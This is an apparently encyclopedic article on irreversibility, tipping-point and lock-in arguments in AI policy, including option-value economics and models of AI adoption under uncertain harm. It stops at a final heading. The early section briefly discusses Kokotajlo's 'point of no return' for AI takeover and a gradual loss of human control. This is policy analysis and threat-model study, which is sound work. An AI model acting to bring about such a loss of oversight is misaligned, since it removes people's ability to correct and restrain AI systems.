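# Irreversibility and tipping-point arguments in AI policy

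## What irreversibility claims say and how they enter AI policy

People who make an irreversibility argument support a policy on the ground that some event would be impossible or prohibitively difficult to reverse. Environmental policymakers have used such arguments for decades, about species loss and melting ice. Scholars of technology have used them about machines that a society adopts and then cannot do without. In debates over artificial intelligence, the event might be the publication of a dangerous model, the spread of specialised chips to places where no government can find them, or the arrival of automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. These arguments are made by people who want to slow AI development, people who want to speed it up, people who oppose regulation, and people who think it is already too late to regulate.

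### Five terms that come apart

Much of the vocabulary comes from climate science, and writers on AI often use the words as if they were interchangeable.

A step is *irreversible* if undoing it is impossible, or so difficult or expensive that nobody will do it. A claim of irreversibility is incomplete unless it specifies who would undo the step, how much effort or money that would take, and over what period. The *Annex I Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a disturbed state as irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that. The same damage can therefore be irreversible over a minister's term in office but reversible over geological time. Who would have to undo the step matters as much as the period. A company that releases an *open-weight model*, one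 whose trained parameters are posted online, can take down its own page but cannot retrieve the copies other people have downloaded.

A *point of no return* is the moment after which nobody can prevent a given outcome, even if nobody noticed it pass. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argued that the date that matters is the day people working to reduce AI risk lose their ability to do so, which may come years before any AI system holds political power. In one of his examples, AI systems are still weak and narrow but earn so much money that political opposition already blocks any slowdown. Glaciers show a similar gap between cause and visible result. The International Cryosphere Climate Initiative, in *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report*, describes glacier losses that will continue for decades to centuries, to an extent that depends on future emissions. This retreat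 is gradual but permanent for anyone planning a water supply.

Kokotajlo concedes that influence might be lost gradually over several years rather than on one day, in which case any single date is a convenient approximation. A comment on *AI timelines and points of no return*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a different problem with a "soft" point of no return, at which people could still switch the AI systems off but too little geopolitical will remains to do it. The commenter objects that such will comes and goes, so it is unclear in what sense its absence marks a point of *no* return.

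A *tipping point* is a level at which a small further change sets off a large, self-reinforcing shift. The Helmholtz Climate Initiative, in *Tipping points*, emphasises that past the threshold the change reinforces itself and continues without the force that started it. Definitions differ on whether the shift must also be permanent. The IPCC's glossary describes systems reorganising "often abruptly and/or irreversibly", and "often" allows for a system that tips and later tips back. IPBES, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, treats permanence as part of the term. Most of the assessments listed in its entry *tipping point* describe rapid change that keeps the system from returning to its former state. Speed is a separate matter, since the IPCC's *Annex VII Glossary* (2021) defines abrupt change only by its pace relative to the system's own history.

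Crossing a tipping point can cause irreversible change. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, in *Climate change and tipping points*, cites past changes in vegetation that were both fast and irreversible once aridity crossed a critical level. But a change can also pass a tipping point and remain reversible. Suppose a third of job applicants start using AI to write their cover letters, the rest feel they must do the same to compete, and nearly everyone does so within one hiring season. If employers respond by replacing cover letters with interviews, the practice can collapse as fast as it spread.

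*Lock-in* is a state that persists because leaving it has become too difficult or expensive, or because nobody has the power to leave. It doesn't require crossing a threshold. A hospital might hand its scheduling to an AI system one ward at a time over ten years, letting the clerks retire as it goes. No single month would look like a turning point, but by the end nobody on the staff would know how to draw up a rota by hand. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes an extreme version of this outcome in a mathematical model, where a society that delegates a skill for a decade needs centuries of practice without AI to recover it. That figure comes from the model's equations, and no one has observed anything like it.

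A *policy threshold* is a line set by a law or company rule, beyond which stated duties apply. The clearest proposed example is a ban on training any AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Crossing the line need not cause any other change in the world, and the line can stop matching the danger it was meant to track. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could match this year's capability two years from now with a ninth of the computation. A fixed limit would then permit models as capable as those it once banned, and the legislature would have to lower it.

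### The standard argument

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, also gives an unusually complete version of the argument. He fears that governments that one day decide to restrain AI development may no longer be able to. His reasoning, in outline, is as follows.

1. Some step in AI development is irreversible: after it, governments can no longer restrain what follows.
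2. Nobody can see in advance where that step lies.
3. Measures that would preserve the ability to restrain AI cost little today.
4. Governments should therefore take those measures now.

The claim that a step is irreversible is a factual one, and technical evidence bears on it. Barnett argues, for instance, that once a developer has trained a dangerous model, no government could prove to a rival that every copy is gone, because ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves more along the way. Of the fifteen worrying developments he lists, he rates five as almost impossible to reverse and four, including the political influence of AI companies, as reversible. Calling something "effectively" irreversible also involves a judgment, because the writer assumes that nobody will accept what reversing it would require.

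The claim that nobody can see the step coming is also factual, but it is about what people know now, and better measurement could make it false. Barnett argues that nobody knows how much spread of AI chips would be too much, or, before a system is trained, what it will be able to do. This ignorance gives his case limited support, because someone who cannot locate a threshold cannot show that it is near or that it still lies ahead.

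The claim of low cost mixes fact and judgment. Economists can estimate what a measure costs, but whether that is "small" depends on who pays and what they compare it with. Barnett wants governments to track existing chips, require location devices that owners cannot switch off, steer small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning chips, oblige developers to report what their systems can do, and open talks between the United States and China. He does not estimate the cost of any of this. A start-up that could no longer buy its own hardware might well dispute that the cost is small. As Barnett says, these measures keep a ban possible without imposing one. The ban itself would cost much more.

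The conclusion that governments should act now is entirely a judgment. It depends on views about how bad and how likely the feared outcome is, and which benefits are worth giving up to avoid it. It also rests on an unstated assumption that the early measures are easy to withdraw if the fear proves groundless. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known *option value*, and Barnett's case amounts to a claim that this value is high and that securing it requires giving up little.

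### The Collingridge dilemma and the precautionary principle

This reasoning is not unique to AI. David Collingridge, of the University of Aston's Technology Policy Unit, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and by the time the need is apparent, change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming". Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains why it occurs. A new technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as firms build it into products, sell it widely and make it part of social and economic life. These same processes make the technology hard to remove.

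Collingridge's wording is milder than many later uses of it. He describes change that is expensive and slow but still possible, so his dilemma describes lock-in more often than strict irreversibility. Advocates of early action tend to emphasise one side of the dilemma, that control is easier early on. The other side is that people acting early do not yet know what the harms will be and may regulate the wrong thing. Barnett's way around this is to propose measures that widen later choices without settling what AI should become. Collingridge himself recommended what he called intelligent trial and error, which meant keeping decisions decentralised, favouring designs that are easy to alter, and making sure that mistakes come to light quickly and do little damage.

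Others have doubted the dilemma or its implications. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that it is not a true dilemma and that it is possible to do justice to both sides of the control problem. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling critically reread Collingridge in light of current concerns about responsibility and accountability in innovation. Adam Thierer, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, is more suspicious. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), an essay for the Technology Liberation Front, he treats the dilemma as a restatement of the familiar complaint that technology outruns the law, with the implied remedy of controlling technologies pre-emptively, while they are new.

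That remedy resembles a legal rule called the *precautionary principle*, under which possible harm that is serious or irreversible can justify protective action before the evidence is conclusive. The phrase translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which took hold in the 1970s when West German lawmakers restricted substances they suspected of damaging forests and seas before the science was settled. Its best-known international wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

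The wording is narrower than its reputation suggests. Governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay, but they may still delay for other reasons. The rule covers only cost-effective measures, and states are to act according to their capabilities. Because the phrase is "serious or irreversible", serious damage qualifies even if it can later be repaired. The text concerns the environment, so applying it to AI is an argument by analogy. Still, it closely resembles Barnett's reasoning, including the condition that the measures be worth their cost.

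Some versions of the precautionary principle are stronger than the one in the Rio Declaration. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) states that an activity should not proceed if people do not fully understand its potential harms. Environmentalists at a 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Thierer means this version when he describes the principle as a bar on innovations whose developers cannot prove them harmless. Much of the dispute over precaution in technology policy arises because one side defends the Rio version while the other attacks the Wingspread version.

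### Four uses of one premise

Writers and governments draw at least four different conclusions about what to do from the premise that some step is irreversible. Their conclusions depend on which loss they fear most and whom they expect to take the step.

People who make irreversibility claims most often conclude that we should stop before the threshold. GZERO Media, in *Can we govern AI before it's too late?*, warns that governments may never get AI governance right if they don't do so soon. Kokotajlo, now executive director of the AI Futures Project, has set out a "Plan A" for delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and discussed it on a podcast from Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) redefines the whole field of AI safety as the task of keeping irreversible power behind layers of procedural and technical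 thresholds.

A government can instead conclude that it must reach the threshold before a rival does. If the first state to automate AI research would gain a lead that nobody could later close, then losing the race is the irreversible event, and slowing down out of caution makes it more likely. Barnett describes this pressure without endorsing it. He writes that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, and that in a war between the United States and China either side might come to see advanced AI as a decisive military advantage. He takes this as a reason for mutual inspection, so that neither side has to slow down on trust alone. People who favor racing and people who favor restraint can agree on every technical fact and still disagree about whether such inspection is achievable.

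Opponents of regulation can also argue from irreversibility, because laws create lock-in too: firms build compliance departments, agencies hire staff, and a legislature may never find time to return to the subject. The Centre for Future Generations, in *The closing window for AI governance*, observes that the European Union's AI Act took over three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. The Centre offers this as evidence that governments move too slowly, but a reader who fears bad rules more than missing ones could cite it as a reason not to pass the next law. However, a law that is difficult to amend is not permanent. The institutions that passed the Act can still change it, whereas no one has that power over a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

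The remaining use of irreversibility claims is to argue for resignation, on the grounds that the step has already happened and the sensible course is to adapt. Thierer's description of the Collingridge dilemma as the extreme difficulty of getting genies back into bottles can be read this way. So can Kokotajlo's remark that a gradual loss of control may have begun years ago, although he draws the practical lesson that plans are worth less if they take long to produce results. People who argue for resignation usually assume that it is either entirely too late to act or not too late at all. Barnett allows for degrees, and says that restraint becomes impossible in some scenarios but in others remains possible with great economic, political or social sacrifice.

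Another reply rejects the premise, shared by all four uses, that AI development can pass a point of no return. It holds that laws, professional ethics and public norms act as an *external brake* on developers. On this view, courts, legislatures and professions can still change what looks irreversible from inside a laboratory or a race.

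## Economic models of adopting a technology that cannot be withdrawn

Barnett's case for early measures rests on the value of keeping a choice open. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out how to calculate that value in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry did so independently the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. They imagined a planner who must decide on an irreversible step, such as developing a wild area, before knowing what the area will be worth later. They showed that a planner who replaces the uncertain future values with their average will take the step too readily.

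### Option value worked through

Suppose a government can dam a valley now or in ten years, and nobody can restore the valley afterwards. The dam would bring a net benefit v in the first decade. Its net benefit over all the later years, V, may be positive or negative, and the government will know which by the end of the first decade. Leaving discounting aside, and writing E[ ] for the average over the possible outcomes, the choices are worth:

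- dam now: v + E[V]
- wait: E[max(V, 0)], because the government will then build only if V is positive

Subtracting one from the other shows that the government should build now only if v exceeds E[max(−V, 0)]. This is the average later loss, where any outcome in which the dam brings a later gain counts as zero.

Suppose a dam yields an immediate benefit v of 10 and a later benefit V of either +60 or −40, with equal odds. Building now is worth 10 + 10 = 20 on average. Waiting is worth 30, because the government learns V before deciding, so half the time it builds and gains 60, and half the time it leaves the valley alone. A planner who uses only the average of V would value waiting at 10, as if it merely postponed the project, and so would build now. Economists call the difference between 30 and 10 quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, since all these values are simple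 averages. If the government could remove the dam at no cost, building now would be worth 10 + 30 = 40 and there would be no reason to wait.

The calculation also assumes that the government learns V whether or not it builds. If it could learn V only from a working dam, it would learn nothing by waiting, the value of waiting would drop back to 10, and the government should build at once. Economists who apply this reasoning to AI disagree mainly about that assumption. The same algebra applies to any commitment that is hard to reverse, and some writers extend it to passing a law.

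### A technology that some sectors cannot give up

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the choice of how fast an economy adopts AI. Each of the economy's many sectors can use an old technology of quality Qₒ, which improves at the rate gₒ, or a new one of quality Qₙ, which improves at the faster rate gₙ. A sector produces Qₒ a year with the old technology and αQₙ with the new one, where α measures how well the new technology suits that sector.

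The new technology may also turn out to be harmful, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. From then on, every sector still using it suffers damage of d × Qₙ a year, so a more capable technology does more harm. Sectors will want to switch back, but a sector that has adopted the technology will be unable to do so with probability η. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

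Nobody knows at the outset whether a disaster is coming. The planner starts with a belief μ that it is, and knows that a coming disaster would arrive at the rate λ per year. Each quiet year is therefore mildly good news, and the belief falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

If λ is 0.05 and nothing goes wrong, a starting belief of 20 per cent falls by 0.8 percentage points in the first year. It falls to about 8 per cent after twenty years and 3 per cent after forty.

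A sector should adopt the new technology when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [ Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (d − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ) ].

The left side is what the sector gains this year by using the new technology. The right side multiplies the chance that a disaster strikes this year (μλ) by the chance that the sector cannot switch back (η) and by the loss it would then suffer. That loss has two parts: the output the old technology would have produced from then on, and the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. Dividing by ρ − g turns a yearly amount that grows at rate g into a present value, for a planner who discounts the future at rate ρ.

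If every sector could switch back, η and the right side would both be zero. Society should then adopt the new technology everywhere as soon as it outperforms the old one, however likely a disaster is. Irreversibility is the only reason for caution under the model's strong assumption that the planner recognises the disaster at once and suffers no damage before it.

Adoption should be gradual because the inequality starts to hold at different times in different sectors. As the belief in a disaster, μ, falls and the new technology's advantage grows, sectors with small potential damage satisfy the inequality first. Adopting everywhere at once would expose the economy to the full loss when the planner knows least. Adoption speeds up later because each halving of μ justifies it in sectors with roughly twice the net damage. The working paper, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and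 Lensman, 2023), reverses the inequality in the condition for this acceleration, but the published version states it correctly.

### Faster growth and slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman calibrate the model by assuming that the old technology grows at 2 per cent a year and the planner discounts at 4 per cent. If a disaster is coming, it takes twenty years to arrive on average. Half the sectors that adopt the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The planner initially puts the probability of a disaster at 20 per cent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the model also covers lesser harms. They find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent.

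Solving the adoption condition with their values gives a fuller timetable. The last row assumes that firms choose for themselves and bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by using the square root of the social damage figure, so if a sector would do damage of four times its output, a firm in it counts damage of only two times output.

| Year in which | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
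|---|---|---|
| the first sector should adopt | 18 | 9 |
| half the sectors should have adopted | 35 | 48 |
| every sector should have adopted | 43 | 59 |
| every sector has adopted, if firms decide | 31 | 40 |

The faster-growing technology starts earlier, because it outperforms the old one sooner, but falls behind after about year 22. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology. At 2.6 per cent growth, the present value of being stuck with a harmful technology is about 71 times the first year's net loss, and at 3.8 per cent it is 500 times. The other is that rapid growth puts most of the technology's benefits far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of them.

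This is the model's most surprising result, but its numerical version is fragile. Both multiples come from the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, which is only 0.2 percentage points in the fast case. If the discount rate is 5 per cent and all else is equal, the order flips, and the faster-growing technology should reach every sector around year 32 and the slower one around year 36. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that faster growth lowers adoption after some date, but at the higher discount rate that effect overtakes the early advantage only when both technologies are already in use everywhere. Using the model to argue that rapid AI progress calls for a slower rollout therefore requires defending a discount rate barely above the rate of progress.

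The result also requires large damage. When the damage is smaller than what the new technology produces, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth speeds up adoption, although a gradual path is still best. If the size of the damage is unknown, any chance that it is large lengthens the wait. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that faster adoption can become optimal if regulators can prevent misuse directly.

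Firms adopt too early because part of the damage falls on others. A tax on using the technology can correct this if the government sets it separately for each sector, equal to the expected damage that firms ignore. A uniform tax delays adoption in every sector but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. The order matters when the sectors most dangerous to society are the ones where firms have least to lose, as when disinformation harms democracy but is profitable for a social media platform. In that case Acemoglu and Lensman favour barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a certain date and letting the others choose freely.

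### Harm that appears only in use

In the slow-growth version of the example, no sector uses the new technology for eighteen years, yet society's estimate of the probability of a disaster falls from 20 to about 9 per cent over that time because the technology has done no harm. The model assumes that society can learn about the risk even when nobody is using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many potential misuses without widespread adoption.

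Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, assumes the opposite in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), where a planner learns about harm only by letting people use AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has similarly said that the only way to deal with the risks is to "ship product and learn" (quoted in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

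The model has two periods. In each, full use of AI brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The planner initially believes that AI is harmful with probability p and chooses the share x of possible uses to allow in the first period. If AI is harmful, the planner finds out with probability x before the second period begins. The planner therefore learns for certain whether AI is harmful only under full use, and learns nothing if no use is allowed. The planner weights the second period by a discount factor δ.

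Take a benefit of 1, damage of 3 and a discount factor of 0.9, and suppose first that the planner can withdraw AI after the first period. Full adoption is then worth

(1 − 3p) + 0.9(1 − p).

The first bracket is the expected net benefit in the first period. In the second period the planner keeps AI only if it proved harmless, which happens with probability 1 − p. At a 30 per cent prior the sum is 0.10 + 0.63 = 0.73, compared with 0.09 from waiting until the second period and then adopting without knowing whether AI is harmful. At a 45 per cent prior, full adoption has an expected loss of 0.35 in the first period and an expected gain of 0.495 in the second, so it is worth 0.145, compared with zero for never adopting. Partial adoption is never better than both full adoption and no adoption, because the payoff is linear or convex in x. Full adoption is worthwhile as long as p is below (1 + δ)b/(d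 + δb), which here is 1.9/3.9, or 48.7 per cent.

Now suppose that whatever the planner adopts in the first period must stay in use in the second. If the planner goes on to full adoption whenever no harm appears, allowing a share x at first is worth

(x + 0.9)(1 − 3p) + 1.8p × x(1 − x).

The first term is the expected net benefit of adopting x now and everything later without learning anything. The second term is the value of learning. A harmful AI exists with probability p and is discovered with probability x. If it is discovered, the planner can spare the remaining share 1 − x a net loss of 2, discounted to 1.8. The value of learning is zero if nobody uses AI, because nothing is discovered, or if everybody does, because nothing remains to protect.

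At a 30 per cent prior, the total is highest when the share adopted, x, is 59 per cent, where it is worth 0.28, against 0.19 for full adoption and 0.09 for none. At a 45 per cent prior, the total is negative for every x, so the planner should stay out. With these numbers, full adoption is best up to a prior of 20.8 per cent, and partial adoption is best from there up to 37.5 per cent. Above that, the best share drops abruptly from about 41 per cent to zero.

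Some of the formulas in the manuscript that Gans submitted for review do not follow from his payoffs. In the reversible case, the manuscript's formula has the denominator d − δb, but the payoffs give d + δb. With the numbers above, this error would raise the cut-off from 48.7 to about 90 per cent. At the 30 per cent prior, the manuscript's formula for partial adoption would give 77 per cent, but the payoffs give 59 per cent. The qualitative conclusions still hold after the correction, and they are repeated in the abstract of the journal version, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025).

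Gans calls the alternative assumption, that people learn about the technology without using it, "lab learning". The table shows how much AI the planner should adopt in the first period under each assumption, given the same benefit, damage and discount factor. The lab-learning results are based on the assumption that tests expose a harmful AI half the time, regardless of how much people use it.

| Prior chance of harm | No learning | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
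|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | all | all | all | all | all |
| 30% | all | all | none | all | 59% |
| 36% | none | none | none | all | 44% |
| 45% | none | none | none | all | none |
| 60% | none | none | none | none | none |

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary on the website of the journal Economic Policy, describes Gans as turning the precautionary argument "on its head". That description fits the case in which the planner can withdraw AI. When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn by use can reduce or increase adoption. A planner who would otherwise have adopted AI fully holds some back, and one who would otherwise have been somewhat too pessimistic to adopt it adopts some. At a 30 per cent prior, a society that accepts irreversibility and expects laboratory tests to help should wait, while one that learns only from use should adopt more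 than half.

With the same numbers and the 30 per cent prior, the ability to withdraw AI raises the value of the whole venture from 0.28 to 0.73, a gain of nearly half of one period's benefit. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans (2024) concludes that governments should look for ways to make AI adoption more reversible and run more small experiments while they can still limit the damage.

### How much a trial has to reveal

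Some harms would show up in laboratory tests, others only in everyday use. Gans accepts that testing before release works well for drugs, building materials and other products that behave in the world much as they do in the laboratory. He doubts that it works when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but have much wider effects once everyone has it. A chatbot may at first demotivate pupils by making assessment harder, but over the years give them a kind of personal tuition that no short trial would detect.

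Acemoglu and Lensman also use schools as their example of a place where AI may be impossible to remove. If both sides are right about schools, the last column of the table applies, and the best policy is to put chatbots into some schools and keep them out of others, unless the prior chance of harm is very low, which would favor an immediate national rollout, or quite high, which would favor a complete ban.

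Gans also assumes that one period of full use reveals any harm for certain. If detection is uncertain, then at the 45 per cent prior, full and reversible adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of detecting the harm in that period is at least 82 per cent. For a harm that takes a generation to show up, or one that researchers dispute for years, the chance would fall below that threshold. Acemoglu and Lensman make an equally generous assumption, that everyone recognises the disaster the moment it arrives. Neither model fully captures the Collingridge dilemma, because neither includes the possibility that a technology becomes harder to remove the longer people use it.

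In both models a single planner decides for everyone, and no rival country might adopt the technology while the planner waits. Neither model can therefore settle the argument that a state must race because others will. Guerreiro and colleagues mention work by Lian and Schaab (2026) on how competition between countries changes the incentives to regulate.

Besides delaying adoption, a planner can prepare for harm by spending in advance on countering misinformation or strengthening computer security. This reduces the damage if harm appears, although Gans points out that it also reduces the value of finding out early. In a separate model, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) considers two competing designs for a new technology, either of which may prove harmful in use. It finds that putting more research into the leading design can be better than funding the neglected one as a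 fallback, because the extra research can make the leading design useful enough to keep even if it does harm. Society may therefore have no reason to regret adopting an irreversible technology if its benefits are large enough.

### Trial releases

In a preprint, Guerreiro and colleagues combine testing with learning by use. A developer can release an AI system to a limited group of users, observe the results, and then offer it to everyone or withdraw it. The chance of learning something from n users is (n/κ)ᵃ, where κ is the number of users that makes learning certain and a is less than 1, so each additional user raises the chance by less than the one before. If κ is a tenth of the population and a is one half, a trial on 2.5 per cent of the population gives a 50 per cent chance of learning. In Gans's model, the same trial would expose a harmful AI only 2.5 per cent of the time.

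This difference explains why Gans finds it best to adopt fully, mostly or not at all, while Guerreiro and colleagues find that small trials can be best. In their model, when the expected harm is low, the best policy is to release the system to everyone at once. When it is high, the best policy is a trial whose size depends on the ratio of the expected later gain per person from the information to the net cost of exposing one more user. In the example above, if the gain is a tenth of the cost, the best trial covers 2.5 per cent of the population. If it is a fifth, the best trial covers the full 10 per cent.

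In the model, unregulated developers run trials that are too large and release some systems that should stay off the market, because most of the harm falls on other people and developers are assumed to be more optimistic than society. A tax on realised harm would make developers account for the harm to others but would not correct for their optimism, since an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay it. A tax on expected harm would have to depend on each developer's beliefs, and developers could pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that a regulator require a trial, limit its size, and then approve or refuse the wider release. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as evidence that firms do hold back a product to learn about its risks. They also cite Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025),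 who find that trial limits that adjust over time work well even when a regulator doesn't know how firms learn.

All of this requires that the developer can withdraw the system after the trial. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as the special case in which the second period carries no weight. The solution then includes no trial, and the regulator allows a system if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms on present evidence and forbids it otherwise. This seems to contradict Gans, who finds a case for partial adoption even when adoption is irreversible.

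The two models define irreversibility differently. In Gans's model, early adopters cannot give up the technology, but the planner can still protect everyone else. This fits a case where some hospitals have reorganised around an AI system and others have not. It does not fit an open-weight AI model, because anyone in the trial group could copy the model and pass it on. Releasing it to 1 per cent of users might then amount to releasing it to everyone, so a trial would protect nobody.

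### Extinction and finite damage

Acemoglu and Lensman base their 20 per cent starting belief partly on a survey about existential risk, but the disaster in their model harms only the sectors that use the new technology, and half of those can escape by switching back. Human extinction would harm every sector, so keeping some on the old technology would not limit the loss, and the model's reason for a gradual rollout would disappear. Learning by use would not help either, because nobody would be left to act on what the first period revealed. Gans mostly leaves such cases aside and focuses on job losses, misinformation and computer security, which he regards as similar to the harms people feared from earlier information technology.

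Another problem with both models is that they measure harm in the same units as output and subtract it, so a large enough gain can always make up for a given loss. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that this may not hold for existential risk, and refer to Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2023). In Jones's model, AI raises economic growth but has a small probability of causing human extinction. Whether society should use it depends heavily on how averse people are to risk and whether the satisfaction they get from consumption has an upper limit.

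A simple calculation assumes that people value a year of life at five times what they consume in it, and that AI will either kill everyone or multiply everyone's consumption. The table shows how the highest probability of extinction that society should accept changes with the assumed value of extra consumption.

| Worth of extra consumption | Consumption rises tenfold | Consumption rises a thousandfold |
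|---|---|---|
| Every extra unit is worth the same | 64% | 99.5% |
| Every doubling is worth the same | 32% | 58% |
| Total worth has an upper limit (relative risk aversion of 2) | 15% | 17% |

Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, assume that every extra unit of consumption is worth the same. On that assumption, a large enough promise of wealth can justify almost any risk of extinction. If the value of consumption has an upper limit, the acceptable risk in this example never exceeds about 17 per cent, however much wealth is promised, and people who place a higher value on life would accept less.

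Faster progress also has opposite effects in the two models. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster growth can be a reason for caution because a more powerful technology does more damage. In the extinction gamble, people lose the life they would have had without AI, and that loss is the same however productive AI might have become. Greater promised gains therefore always raise the acceptable risk, but the increase can be large or almost zero, depending on how much people would value being enormously rich.

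## Arguments over whether the framing improves or distorts policy

Before an economic model can estimate the value of caution, someone has to decide which losses to count and which of them are permanent. Lawyers, policy analysts and philosophers argue mostly about that decision. Some think governments undervalue flexibility and that considering irreversible losses corrects this. Others answer that every choice, including delay, rules out some options. Still others object to the vocabulary because they think talk of thresholds misleads policymakers about how technology develops.

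### Paying a premium to keep choices open

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies option value to regulation in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He argues that when a harm is irreversible and nobody knows how large or likely it is, regulators should buy an "option" to prevent it later, a rule he calls the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Regulators need not spend money to do this, since any precaution that keeps a later choice open counts. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes the same rule as "paying a premium to freeze the status quo" while new information comes in.

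*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) takes its conditions from Anthony Fisher, who co-wrote the 1974 article on option value. They are the same as in the dam example: uncertainty about the future, a prospect of learning more with time, and an irreversible step. Paying the premium has no benefit if regulators would learn nothing by waiting.

Sunstein requires that a loss be serious as well as irreversible before it justifies special precautions. Every loss is irreversible in the trivial sense that time runs one way, so even an afternoon spent on tennis instead of work can't be recovered. Losing a wisdom tooth is also irreversible, but nobody calls for special precautions against it. Similarly, plaintiffs who want a court to halt a project before trial must show harm that is both serious and irreparable.

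Sunstein also separates option value from a second thing people mean when they call a loss irreversible, that what was lost was unique. Someone who mourns an extinct species does not think any sum of money would replace it. Sunstein does not conclude that such things are infinitely valuable, and a regulator cannot use this second meaning to decide how much to spend. But it strengthens the objection to models in which enough growth makes up for any loss, because a person may see the end of human self-government as a loss of this kind.

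Sunstein raises the main objection to his principle himself. Cutting fossil fuel use may push a country towards nuclear power, which has its own irreversible risks, and money spent on cleaner factories cannot be recovered if climate change turns out to be mild. Regulators, he writes, usually face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". He still favours stronger action on climate, because he judges that the losses from warming are larger than those from preventing it. Regulators who apply his principle look for permanent losses, and must then compare the ones they find.

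### Building the capacity to regulate

One way round the objection is to look for precautions that foreclose very little. The legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid heavy rules on AI for now and build up their ability to regulate it later. They rest the case on four assumptions:

1. AI as consequential as the agricultural or industrial revolution may arrive within ten years.
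2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to manage its risks and benefits.
3. A technology with such military importance will end up under some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build competent institutions, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

They do not defend the first assumption, and a reader who rejects it has little reason to accept the rest. If all four assumptions hold, they want developers to report safety information to government and publish their safety policies, with independent audits to follow. They also want protection for employees who report dangers, government testing of new models, better security against theft, and higher pay for technical staff in public agencies. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. They estimate that an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to email the government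 once every few months.

They also want definitions that an agency can update. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the legislature would have needed to pass a new law to change that figure. The governor vetoed the bill. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

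The word "radical" refers to how much Winter and Bullock would spend. They argue that governments should pay almost any sum for measures likely to help, since even a 5 per cent chance of improving such a transition would justify the cost many times over. By the same reasoning, a small chance of a better outcome should also justify some slowing of innovation, which they are reluctant to accept. They answer that the stakes of slowing innovation are also enormous, because advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. The symmetry objection therefore applies to their own proposal, but only to measures that slow developers down.

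Libertarian critics worry that officials given new powers will start seeing problems that seem to call for their use. Winter and Bullock concede the danger but reply that their measures mostly supply information, which is hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can oversee the agencies. They leave broader emergency powers off their list because governments might use such powers to entrench themselves.

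A more serious weakness seems to be that a government that knows about a danger may still lack the legal power to act on it. Winter and Bullock point out that only 27 bills passed by Congress became law in 2023. They use this to oppose a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, because they expect Congress would neither repeal the ban nor replace it. But the low number is also a reason to doubt any plan in which Congress learns of a threat first and legislates afterwards. They suggest if-then rules, which a legislature passes in advance and which take effect only when a stated event occurs. Such rules would help more than better reporting alone.

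### Holding off on AI bills

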